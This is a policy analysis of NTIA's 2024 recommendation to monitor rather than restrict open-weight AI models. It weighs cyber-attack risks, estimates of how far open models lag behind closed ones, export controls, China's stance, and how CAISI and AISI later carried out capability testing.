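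The evidence therefore suggests that releasing a highly capable open model helps attackers more at first, at least against software whose owners are slow to patch. It could well help defenders more when a developer has enough staff to check new code before shipping it. Both conclusions are uncertain because nobody has counted how many break-ins open models have prevented or caused.

So far the harm looks serious but not catastrophic. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. After a wave of critical flaws in October 2026, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but he was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word for such an expensive and turbulent period.

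The NCSC's warning a month later, quoted in Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), counts against Saxe's July assurance that no crisis was in sight. But the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, which supports his advice that defenders use AI first to fix basic problems such as exposed administrator pages, outdated software and accounts protected only by a password. Organizations can start on most of these without the most advanced model, open or closed.

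## Why did the report recommend monitoring over restriction?

NTIA could not tell how much open models helped attackers, or whether they helped defenders more, but it still had to advise the President. It considered three policies and recommended monitoring, along with some encouragement of openness. It left restrictions as an option for later.

### The three options

NTIA listed the advantages and drawbacks of each policy in its chapter on recommendations.

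| Policy | What the government would do | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Ban or license the release of some weights, control their export, or make developers widen access in stages | Malicious users find it harder to alter models, and rival countries cannot build on them | Less transparency and safety research; talent and investment may move abroad; other countries may publish similar weights |
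| Monitor | Track open and closed models and prepare to respond | Time to hire experts; narrower measures; most benefits of openness continue | Costs for the government and companies, especially small ones; disclosures may expose trade secrets; the risks of open weights remain |
| Accept or promote openness | Leave risks to the industry, or support open models with subsidies and government purchasing | Least regulatory burden; more access for small businesses and academics | Officials understand the risks less well, and more openness may make them worse |

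The drawbacks of restrictions depend heavily on how broad they are. NTIA thought that rules for particular classes of model might do less damage than broad ones, but warned that badly chosen criteria could miss important risks. The only cost specific to hacking that it listed was extra government spending on cyber defense, a possible drawback of both monitoring and promoting openness, and it didn't estimate the amount.

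### The argument in steps

NTIA never set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to roughly this:

1. In 2024, the evidence was too weak to show that restrictions were justified, or that they never would be.
2. Restricting weights immediately would slow research and make models harder to inspect. It would also reduce the supply of evidence that the government needed.
3. If other countries allowed developers to publish similar weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.
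4. Monitoring would let the government gather evidence and build expertise while leaving it free to restrict future models.
5. The government should therefore monitor, and restrict later if the evidence calls for it.

The conclusion also depends on officials noticing a danger and acting before somebody publishes the weights. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks. Much of its advice was about building that ability.

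Restrictions on open models would remove some of the government's evidence, but not all of it. NTIA expected closed models to provide much of the early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. Officials could keep testing closed models even if they banned the release of open ones. But they would lose useful evidence of how people alter and use open models in practice, and outside researchers would have fewer advanced models to examine in full.

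NTIA also recorded a free-speech objection from CDT, Mozilla and others, who argued that the First Amendment might protect publishing weights, as some courts had held for software code. NTIA cited an opposing view and left the question to lawyers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still classify limits on open release as a "prior restraint", meaning a government block on publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled and wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. The objection might therefore affect how the government designs a restriction even if it does not rule one out.

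### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA recommended that the government keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose one or more indicators to measure, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

To collect evidence, the government would support research and encourage audits of both open and closed models, requiring audits where the law allowed. It would also decide which models needed testing before developers released the weights, and make the results public as far as possible. NTIA did not say a bad result should block release.

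Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also track how long open models took to catch up with closed ones, a period NTIA called the policymaking runway.

If a threshold were crossed, officials would only have to consider a restriction. NTIA wanted them to intervene when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. Earlier in the report, it wrote "sufficiently outweigh", which could be a lower standard. It did not explain the difference, so officials could cite the report to justify either acting or not acting.

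The possible actions went well beyond banning weights. The government could:

- keep a model from the public altogether, including through an API;
- allow public access to a hosted model but not to its weights;
- require a license before release, or decide who may use which capabilities;
- make hosting platforms remove restricted weights or limit access to them;
- limit access to dangerous datasets or physical materials;
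- improve phishing filters and the moderation of online content;
- make the systems under attack more resilient, and help victims.

NTIA expected that the best measures would often not restrict the weights. This is plausible for phishing, because a good filter stops a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. It is less convincing for attacks like Epoch AI's on Firefox, which worked against fully updated browsers.

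### The decision grid

In an appendix, NTIA showed how officials might apply the procedure to the risk that foundation models let more people make a weapon. Its two indicators were how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get.

The numbers in the grid stand for possible responses: 0 is doing nothing, 1 is restricting open weights and access to closed models, 2 is restricting materials, and 3 is putting security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API.

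| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

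Suppose a model lets someone with a master's degree in the field make a weapon from unregulated specialty materials. Officials would then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law already controls the materials tightly but an average person could still make the weapon, the grid's only option is to restrict models.

NTIA presented the grid as an illustration of the process, without endorsing its thresholds or responses. Even so, a surprising number of its cells, 11 of 16, include restrictions. The grid also does not fully apply NTIA's marginal-risk test. NTIA wanted experts to consider how much help a model adds, but the grid does not account for whether an open model adds more than a closed one, or whether someone has already published an equally useful model. It also leaves out the benefits of openness.

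NTIA offered no cyber version, so the one below is only an illustration. It keeps the attacker's skill as a factor but replaces the supply of materials with the target's defenses, since hacking requires no special materials. It counts only break-ins the attacker could not have managed with tools already available.

| Targets the new model exposes | Beginner | Trained IT worker | Professional hacker |
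|---|---|---|---|
| Old flaws left unpatched, weak passwords | Fix the targets | Fix the targets | Keep monitoring |
| Up-to-date software, ordinary protections | Restrict or delay the weights; speed up updates | Delay the weights; speed up updates | Speed up updates |
| Several layers of defense, constant monitoring | Restrict the weights | Restrict the weights | Delay the weights; give defenders early access |

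For poorly protected targets, the obvious remedy is to fix the weakness. Owners of better-protected targets have already done this, so controlling access to the model matters more there. A professional could probably break into the weakest targets without the model, so that cell needs no new action.

The attacks that the NCSC described in November 2026 belong mainly in the top row, because they relied on familiar weaknesses. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox belong in the middle row and, given the preparation they took, probably fit best in the column for a trained IT worker. The suggested response under the grid would therefore have been a delay and faster updates. Z.ai did delay releasing the weights, but only by two weeks.

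The grid would be better with a third factor, the user's skill and resources. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that a threat depends on these as well as on the model. When Anthropic used Mythos to find dangerous flaws, it had expert staff and enormous computing power. Someone who downloads an equally good model may have neither. But the columns can shift if a skilled group later packages its methods for beginners, when it is too late for officials to delay the release of the weights.

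The weapons case is also easier in one respect, because a government can regulate a fairly small number of suppliers of dangerous materials. Fixing vulnerable computers requires action from millions of owners, many of whom will act slowly or not at all.

### Release cannot be undone

A government can lift a restriction, but NTIA acknowledged that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A government that chooses to monitor first can therefore later restrict only those capabilities that no developer has yet published.

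This difference is a reason to wait, even when a release looks worthwhile on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 100 points, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and causing a net loss of 300 points. If the model is harmless, waiting a year reduces the benefit by 10 points.

| Choice | Result if harmless | Result if dangerous | Average |
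|---|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait a year, with tests that catch every dangerous model | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 90 | −300 | 12 |

Publishing immediately has a positive result on average, but waiting for tests is much better if the tests work. With these numbers, waiting is better if the tests would catch a dangerous model more than about 13% of the time and never reject a harmless one. If the developer learns nothing from the tests, waiting only delays the benefits.

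If the chance that a model is dangerous is below about 3%, publishing immediately is better even when perfect tests are available, because the certain loss from delay outweighs the small risk. For hacking, the chance may have been roughly that low in early 2024, since the open models in the Illinois studies had failed every test. The fact that a release can't be undone did not by itself make NTIA's advice wrong at the time, but it became a much better reason to wait once open models could exploit current software.

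A developer can learn a good deal about how people use a model by releasing it in stages before publishing the weights. Supporters of open release can object that waiting teaches little because people use a model in ways no laboratory test predicts, and NTIA agreed that technical tests can't anticipate everything that happens once a model is in wide use. Staged release, however, doesn't rely on laboratory tests alone. Anthony Barrett commented to NTIA that developers should first offer limited or hosted access, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appeared over a long enough period. NTIA listed mandatory staged release as a possible restriction but did not recommend requiring it.

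Hosted access lets a developer see what ordinary users and some attackers try to do, while keeping the ability to shut it off. It doesn't show what people will do after removing the safeguards, but a developer can test that privately, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Staged release therefore answers much of the objection if the stages are long enough. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights 11 days later, on July 27, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. NTIA cited a view that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so 11 days leaves little time to find a problem and even less to fix it.

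### What if other countries publish anyway?

Supporters of release also argue that waiting protects nobody if someone else publishes an equally capable model. NTIA made this argument about foreign releases, but it was weaker in 2024 than it is now. NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. A US restriction would therefore have covered many of the models that attackers were most likely to want, although France's Mistral was already publishing capable ones. At the time, NTIA worried that China and other rivals would build on American weights.

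By 2026, the strongest open models were Chinese. Blocking an American model no better than these would do little to stop attackers and would deprive American users of a domestic alternative.

A restriction could still delay attackers if it covered an American model that is well ahead of every open one. Webster reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the leading American models. If an American company published its best weights, attackers everywhere would get those abilities months earlier. The delay from a restriction would last only until the Chinese models caught up, and its value would depend on how defenders used it. Mozilla used a similar head start to fix hundreds of flaws.

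The United States could also try to ban the use of Chinese weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that such a ban would stop legitimate American users while attackers abroad would still download the model. The article compares his objection to the claim that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them, and argues that safety reviews must be able to keep dangerous models off the market.

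The comparison with guns is only partly helpful. A ban can make guns scarce because someone has to manufacture and transport each one, whereas copying weights costs almost nothing. Running a large model still requires expensive hardware, and Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth to run at full capacity. A ban would therefore have more effect on companies that rent out access to a model than on a group with its own computers. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, favors mandatory safety tests for all models over a special ban on Chinese ones. This would treat similar risks alike, as NTIA wanted, but it would not solve the problem of weights already public.

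### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". An export control therefore has to apply while a company can still refuse to hand something over.

Khawam begins with a case where such a company existed. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The department could not have done the same to a published model. American export rules exempt widely disseminated software, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.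 Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* adds that open models had escaped export licensing because nobody can contain their distribution in practice.

As a result, the government could most easily control the models whose developers already had some control over misuse. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days and argues that this helped Chinese developers of cheaper open alternatives. An attacker who lost access to a monitored model could switch to an unmonitored one, so the control may have made open weights more appealing by comparison.

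Before a Chinese company publishes a model, the United States can still try to limit the company's access to computing power and its use of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses a new Commerce rule that restricts China's use of advanced computers over the internet. In July 2026, according to Lawfare, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible. CNAS (2026) argues more broadly for direct action to weaken China's AI developers, which it describes as the most durable way to reduce the risks of their models.

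These measures could delay a dangerous model, but they also slow useful ones, and none of them stops a company from publishing what it has already built. Chip controls may even give Chinese startups another reason to publish their models' weights. Webster notes that startups with few advanced chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own hardware.

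Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, thinks export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. But controls that cannot preserve America's lead might still improve security by giving defenders a few more months to patch vulnerabilities. The future of the controls is also uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group described a choice between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing the controls on chips and computing, but considered a middle path more likely.

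Once an open model is released, the companies that host it are probably best placed to limit misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for the government to drop export controls that don't work, argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to deal with problems. A host can screen requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. None of the hosts that Epoch's researchers used blocked their attacks on Firefox, so hosts could clearly do more. Screening would mostly affect attackers who cannot afford their own hardware, and some of them would move to less careful hosts abroad.

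All of these controls burden legitimate users. An article at Just Security warns that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their customers are, which would end the open access that makes the models useful.

### Could China restrict its own models?

NTIA treated foreign releases mainly as a limit on what American policy could achieve. But China's policy may change. Webster argues that Beijing certainly has the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and he infers from their continuing releases that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

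Chinese authorities had reasons to allow open models, which spread Chinese technology around the world, attract investment and talent to startups, and undercut expensive American services. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some observers took this as a firm commitment. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues had likewise found in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that government support mattered a great deal to Chinese open models but might not last.

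Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open releases, since the state already monitors Chinese cyberspace closely. A model that helped someone develop a biological weapon might, although officials could require better safeguards instead of ending open releases. He thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would lead to restrictions. A disaster caused with a Chinese model could also change Beijing's position by damaging the country's reputation.

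But he expects the threshold for cyber risk to be hard to predict. China already considers itself very vulnerable to American hacking, so another capable model may not change officials' view of the danger much. For that to happen, they would have to believe it gave important new capabilities to attackers who had the skill, computing resources and motivation to target China and lacked only a better model.

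Webster wrote this on August 17, 2026, and asked what Beijing would do about a model as capable as Mythos. Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 later that month. By Webster's reasoning, officials did not find the risk of that release unacceptable either. But GLM 5.3 was weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, so Beijing may still find the risk of a more capable model unacceptable. Officials also may not yet have understood what GLM 5.3 could do.

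Chinese companies could also keep their best models closed without an order from Beijing. Alibaba did this with the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, probably for business reasons, but went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

Webster adds that Chinese officials may feel safe allowing releases because they expect American developers, who are ahead, to run into new dangers first. The officials could then learn from the American response. If so, how the United States handles its own most advanced models may affect what China later allows, and an American restriction that looks pointless on its own could help bring about a matching Chinese one. NTIA acknowledged that restrictions depend heavily on agreement with other countries, and advised the government to prioritize international cooperation. Its point about foreign releases therefore supports negotiating with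 Beijing as much as it supports leaving American weights unrestricted.

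## How much warning can monitoring give?

With or without China's agreement, NTIA's plan works only if officials see a danger in closed models some time before it appears in open ones. The time they have, called the policymaking runway, starts when leading closed models gain a capability and ends when open-weight models gain it too.

Closed models can serve as a leading indicator, warning of a risk before open models pose it. NTIA expected open models to show similar behavior and performance "within months or years". If a closed model learns to break into company networks, officials can expect an open model to do the same later and use the time in between to decide whether to restrict it. NTIA therefore wanted auditors to examine closed models, especially those ahead of the best open ones. It also recommended comparing open and closed models on complex tasks over time, because a shrinking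 gap would show when an open model was about to catch up.

NTIA wrote that the amount of lead time would affect how fast policymakers had to respond, but it did not say how much the government would need.

### Evidence that arrives after release

NTIA admitted that the evidence for a restriction might come too late. In one place it wrote that such evidence might arise only after someone had "developed or released" a model with the dangerous ability, and in another only after release. The timing determines how much warning there is. Evidence from a closed model already on the market leaves the runway, meaning the time until an open model has the same ability. Evidence from a closed model still in the laboratory leaves longer, and evidence from an open model leaves no time at all. NTIA expected the problem to continue unless research and monitoring improved.

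For example, Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 in late August 2026. Epoch AI released its measurement of the model's cyber ability about seven weeks later, on October 16. The Firefox study, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), followed on October 29, two months after the weights were published.

Anthropic had given a more general warning on April 7, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted by Lambert). Officials who acted on that warning would have had nearly five months, while those who waited for proof that an open model could attack a current browser would have had no time.

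Evidence of actual harm takes even longer. More than a month after the release of GLM 5.3's weights, and a few weeks before the wave of critical flaws in October, Lambert wrote that he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He considered the warnings about open models a falsifiable prediction and expected real answers to start arriving. Waiting for those answers is a fair way to settle an argument between commentators, but it can't help a government decide whether a developer should release a model, because the evidence comes only after the release.

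### What commenters estimated in 2024

NTIA collected commenters' estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones in endnote 32. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared benchmark scores and put the lag at around 18 months. Unlearn.AI, which applies AI to clinical trials, estimated that open models were 6 to 12 months behind OpenAI's, and possibly further behind in specialized fields.

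Stability AI gave examples instead of a single estimate. Llama 2 70B took about 8 months to rival OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Abu Dhabi's Falcon-180B took about 10 months to exceed it. Stability contrasted this with the 28 months that the open model GPT-J took to approach GPT-2, and concluded that the gap was closing. The 28-month figure is doubtful, because OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model.

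Others thought no general estimate was possible. Meta wrote that too many things varied, including developers' business models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, said that the main obstacle for open developers was funding, which a handful of wealthy backers could withdraw at any time. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, suggested asking developers about their plans, but noted that they might not want to answer and had no duty to.

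Meta had a point. Stability's examples also leave out every ability that open models had not yet matched, including hacking, which makes the lag look shorter than it was. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in April 2024 none of the open models in the Illinois study could exploit a single one-day vulnerability, so the lag for that skill was probably already longer than a year. None of the estimates in the endnote dealt with hacking specifically.

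### Measuring the cyber lag in 2026

In July 2026, Britain's AISI found that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI measures the lag by matching each open model with a closed model that performs about equally well and counting the months between their releases.

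Part of the study uses 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight require ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

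AISI also ran the models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where they must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber tasks. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

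Long attacks are harder for a weaker model because its failures accumulate. If one model succeeds at 98% of individual steps and another at 95%, they look almost equal on single tasks. But if each has to complete 32 steps in a row without retries, the better model finishes 52% of the time and the other only 19%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the difference is probably smaller in practice.

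AISI still treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The ranges had no active defenders, so they don't show how any of these models would do against a well-guarded network. AISI also did little to bring out the open models' best performance, so their real lag may be slightly shorter than measured.

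In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber capabilities. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the lag with the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, which is between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models in October had reached 171. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

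The two results are closer than they seem because their counts end at different points. AISI counts up to the developer's release of the open model, whereas Lee and Barry counted up to mid-October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Ending their count at the release gives roughly five months, which is within AISI's range. This shorter figure is better for planning because the time to prepare ends when the weights become public.

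A method based on task length gives a similar result. In a study described second-hand by the site 4o4-ai, security professionals said how long various hacking tasks take them, and the researchers then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. By this measure, GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind.

When AISI published its July study, the best closed models had already pulled ahead, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 making some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat these jumps on the same schedule, but they roughly did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about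 five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

### A small general lag can hide a large cyber lag

Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025, and later at four months for January to May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the statistical comparisons. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows from four months to six.

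Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

Raschka (2026) used another general index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that several leading open models were two to six months behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because a month had passed. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released a week before NTIA published its report, had been 71 days behind. So at least one open model was already much closer to the frontier in general ability than the estimates in endnote 32 suggested.

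In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. If every new model passes an old test, the test will show no gap between them even if there is one.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July 2026, shows that a general score can badly mislead officials about a model's hacking ability. Raschka found it 95 days behind in general ability. That same month, AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested its cyber capabilities. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports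 how often models built exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models succeeded in an average of 20 of 41 attempts, and Kimi K3 in none.

The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, the model could have picked up Claude's general skills but not its most advanced hacking skills, because Anthropic's filters block requests for those. AISI had switched off such filters when it tested the American models, so it saw abilities that ordinary users could hardly reach. This guess would explain the results, but nobody has confirmed it. Even if it is right, it doesn't guarantee a long lag in hacking skills, because a developer can teach a model to hack by letting it practice, as Z.ai did with GLM 5.3.

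### From lag to usable warning

Officials can't use the whole lag, because the work of responding takes up part of it:

usable warning = lag − (time to test + time to decide + time to put a rule into force)

Officials might need one month to test the closed model, two to decide what to do and three to bring a rule into force. If the lag between closed and open models is five months, the rule would take effect one month after the release of the open weights it was meant to stop.

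NTIA's own work gives some idea of how long such a process can take. The agency published its report nine months after Biden signed the order, and in that time it had only prepared advice, not tested anything or written rules.

| Estimate of the lag | Lag in months | Months left after a nine-month process |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | 18 | 9 |
| Unlearn.AI, 2024 | 6 to 12 | −3 to 3 |
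| Stability AI's examples, 2024 | 8 to 10 | −1 to 1 |
| AISI, cyber, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | −3 to 1 |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 | −5 to −2 |
| Lee and Barry, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | −3 to −2 |

On the 2026 figures, an inquiry as long as NTIA's that began the day a closed model showed a dangerous ability would end two to five months after an open model had the same ability. Even in 2024, only the longest estimate of the lag between closed and open models left a comfortable margin. NTIA did not compare the estimates in its endnote with the time its own inquiry had taken.

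The comparison is a little harsh because NTIA was conducting a broad inquiry, and officials facing a specific danger could move faster. The Commerce Department did so with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it had only one company to notify. A rule on open weights would have to cover every developer close to the same ability.

A plan can also fail because the lag changes. In 2025, officials might have taken the middle of AISI's range, eight months, and designed a six-month process with two months to spare. The middle of the 2026 range is five and a half months, so the same process would now finish about two weeks late. Even if the typical lag held steady, it would be the wrong basis for a plan, because some open models will arrive sooner.

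Software companies and other defenders can use the warning time without waiting for new regulation, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time for them. Four months may be too short to introduce regulation but long enough to patch a great deal of software.

### What lengthens the runway

Officials gain time if they test closed models before release. Two months of early access gives them two more months of usable warning, as long as they act on what they find. Early testing may also reveal abilities that public benchmarks miss, since both Epoch and Raschka note that companies may have stronger models in private. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber reviews of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the framework did not yet cover open ones.

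Testing an open model before its weights come out gives officials much less time to act. NIST published its assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. The result was reassuring, but if it had been alarming, officials would have had four days to persuade a Chinese company to change its plans. Moonshot also left little time with its next model, which it announced on October 24 with a promise to release the weights by November 4, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). AISI published its results almost five weeks after the weights came out, although it may have briefed officials earlier.

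Agreeing on thresholds in advance saves time on the decision. If a rule is already set to take effect when a model reaches a certain score, officials need perhaps a month to test and two weeks to confirm the result, which leaves three and a half months of a five-month lag. NTIA's thresholds would save less time, because officials would still have to do most of the deciding after a model crossed one.

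An automatic rule with a badly chosen threshold would hold back harmless models. This is a real concern because the index scores can rest on a handful of tests. As a compromise, crossing the threshold could trigger a temporary delay in releasing the weights while officials weigh the risks against the benefits.

Developers can also give defenders more time. Maier reports that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This is encouraging, but the model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, so it remained good at long attacks. Someone with the weights may also be able to train some of the lost ability back in.

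### What shortens it

Training on a closed model's answers lets a developer copy skills without repeating all the work behind them. If The Decoder is right about Kimi K3, this shortens the lag in general skills more than the lag in cyber skills, and the filters on closed models help preserve the difference. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would get its skills without any lag.

Developers have also found cheaper ways to improve a model they already have. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai wrote that "every gain comes from post-training" in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In post-training, the developer trains a model for particular kinds of work after it has learned from its main body of data. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. About two months later, GLM-5.3 matched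 some of the best models at finding flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Officials who watch for expensive new base models as a warning sign would have missed both.

Cheaper training also weakens the obstacle that EleutherAI described in 2024, because a developer that needs less money depends less on its backers. NTIA thought it quite possible that personal computers would someday train models comparable to the most advanced ones of 2024. If that happened, the government would have too many potential developers to watch.

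When an ability reaches open models, it usually costs less to use. One full run on an AISI range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. The cost of hardware for the largest open models may not be a barrier for long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

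## What did the US government do with the recommendation?

In July 2024, NTIA admitted that the government lacked "the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks" from foundation models. Over the next two years, the government became fairly good at testing open models. It published the results but did not say how bad a result would have to be for it to restrict a model. In June 2026, it restricted closed models because of their hacking ability.

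### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the government's standards agency, NIST, was responsible for testing the leading models. In August it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By December it and Britain's AISI had jointly tested a new model from each company, including for hacking skills. Both models were closed, so the tests provided the kind of early warning NTIA had in mind.

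President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. NTIA's report was not binding, so the revocation had no direct legal effect on it, but it removed two measures that would have helped the government carry out the recommendation. The order had directed Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, and it had launched the "AI Talent Surge", a federal hiring drive that NTIA praised and wanted to continue.

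In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A month later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which combined two of the three policies NTIA had considered. The plan favored promoting open weights. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights, promised them a supportive environment, and tasked NTIA with encouraging small businesses to use open models. Transformer wrote that the US government saw geostrategic value in such models, but that the risks, and the policies needed to reduce them, "remain largely unaddressed".

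The administration also continued the monitoring by telling CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national-security risks, including cyber risks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the administration also told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to assess how widely people use foreign AI.

NTIA wanted officials to compare open models with closed ones, but CAISI mainly compares American models with Chinese ones. For now the difference matters little, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. It would matter if an American company published the weights of a very capable model, because a chart of Chinese progress would not include that model.

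### CAISI's cyber results

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST reported that the gap between the two groups was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. In December, CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that Moonshot AI had released the month before. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on two cyber benchmarks. CVE-Bench requires a model to exploit real flaws in web applications, and Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges.

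| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
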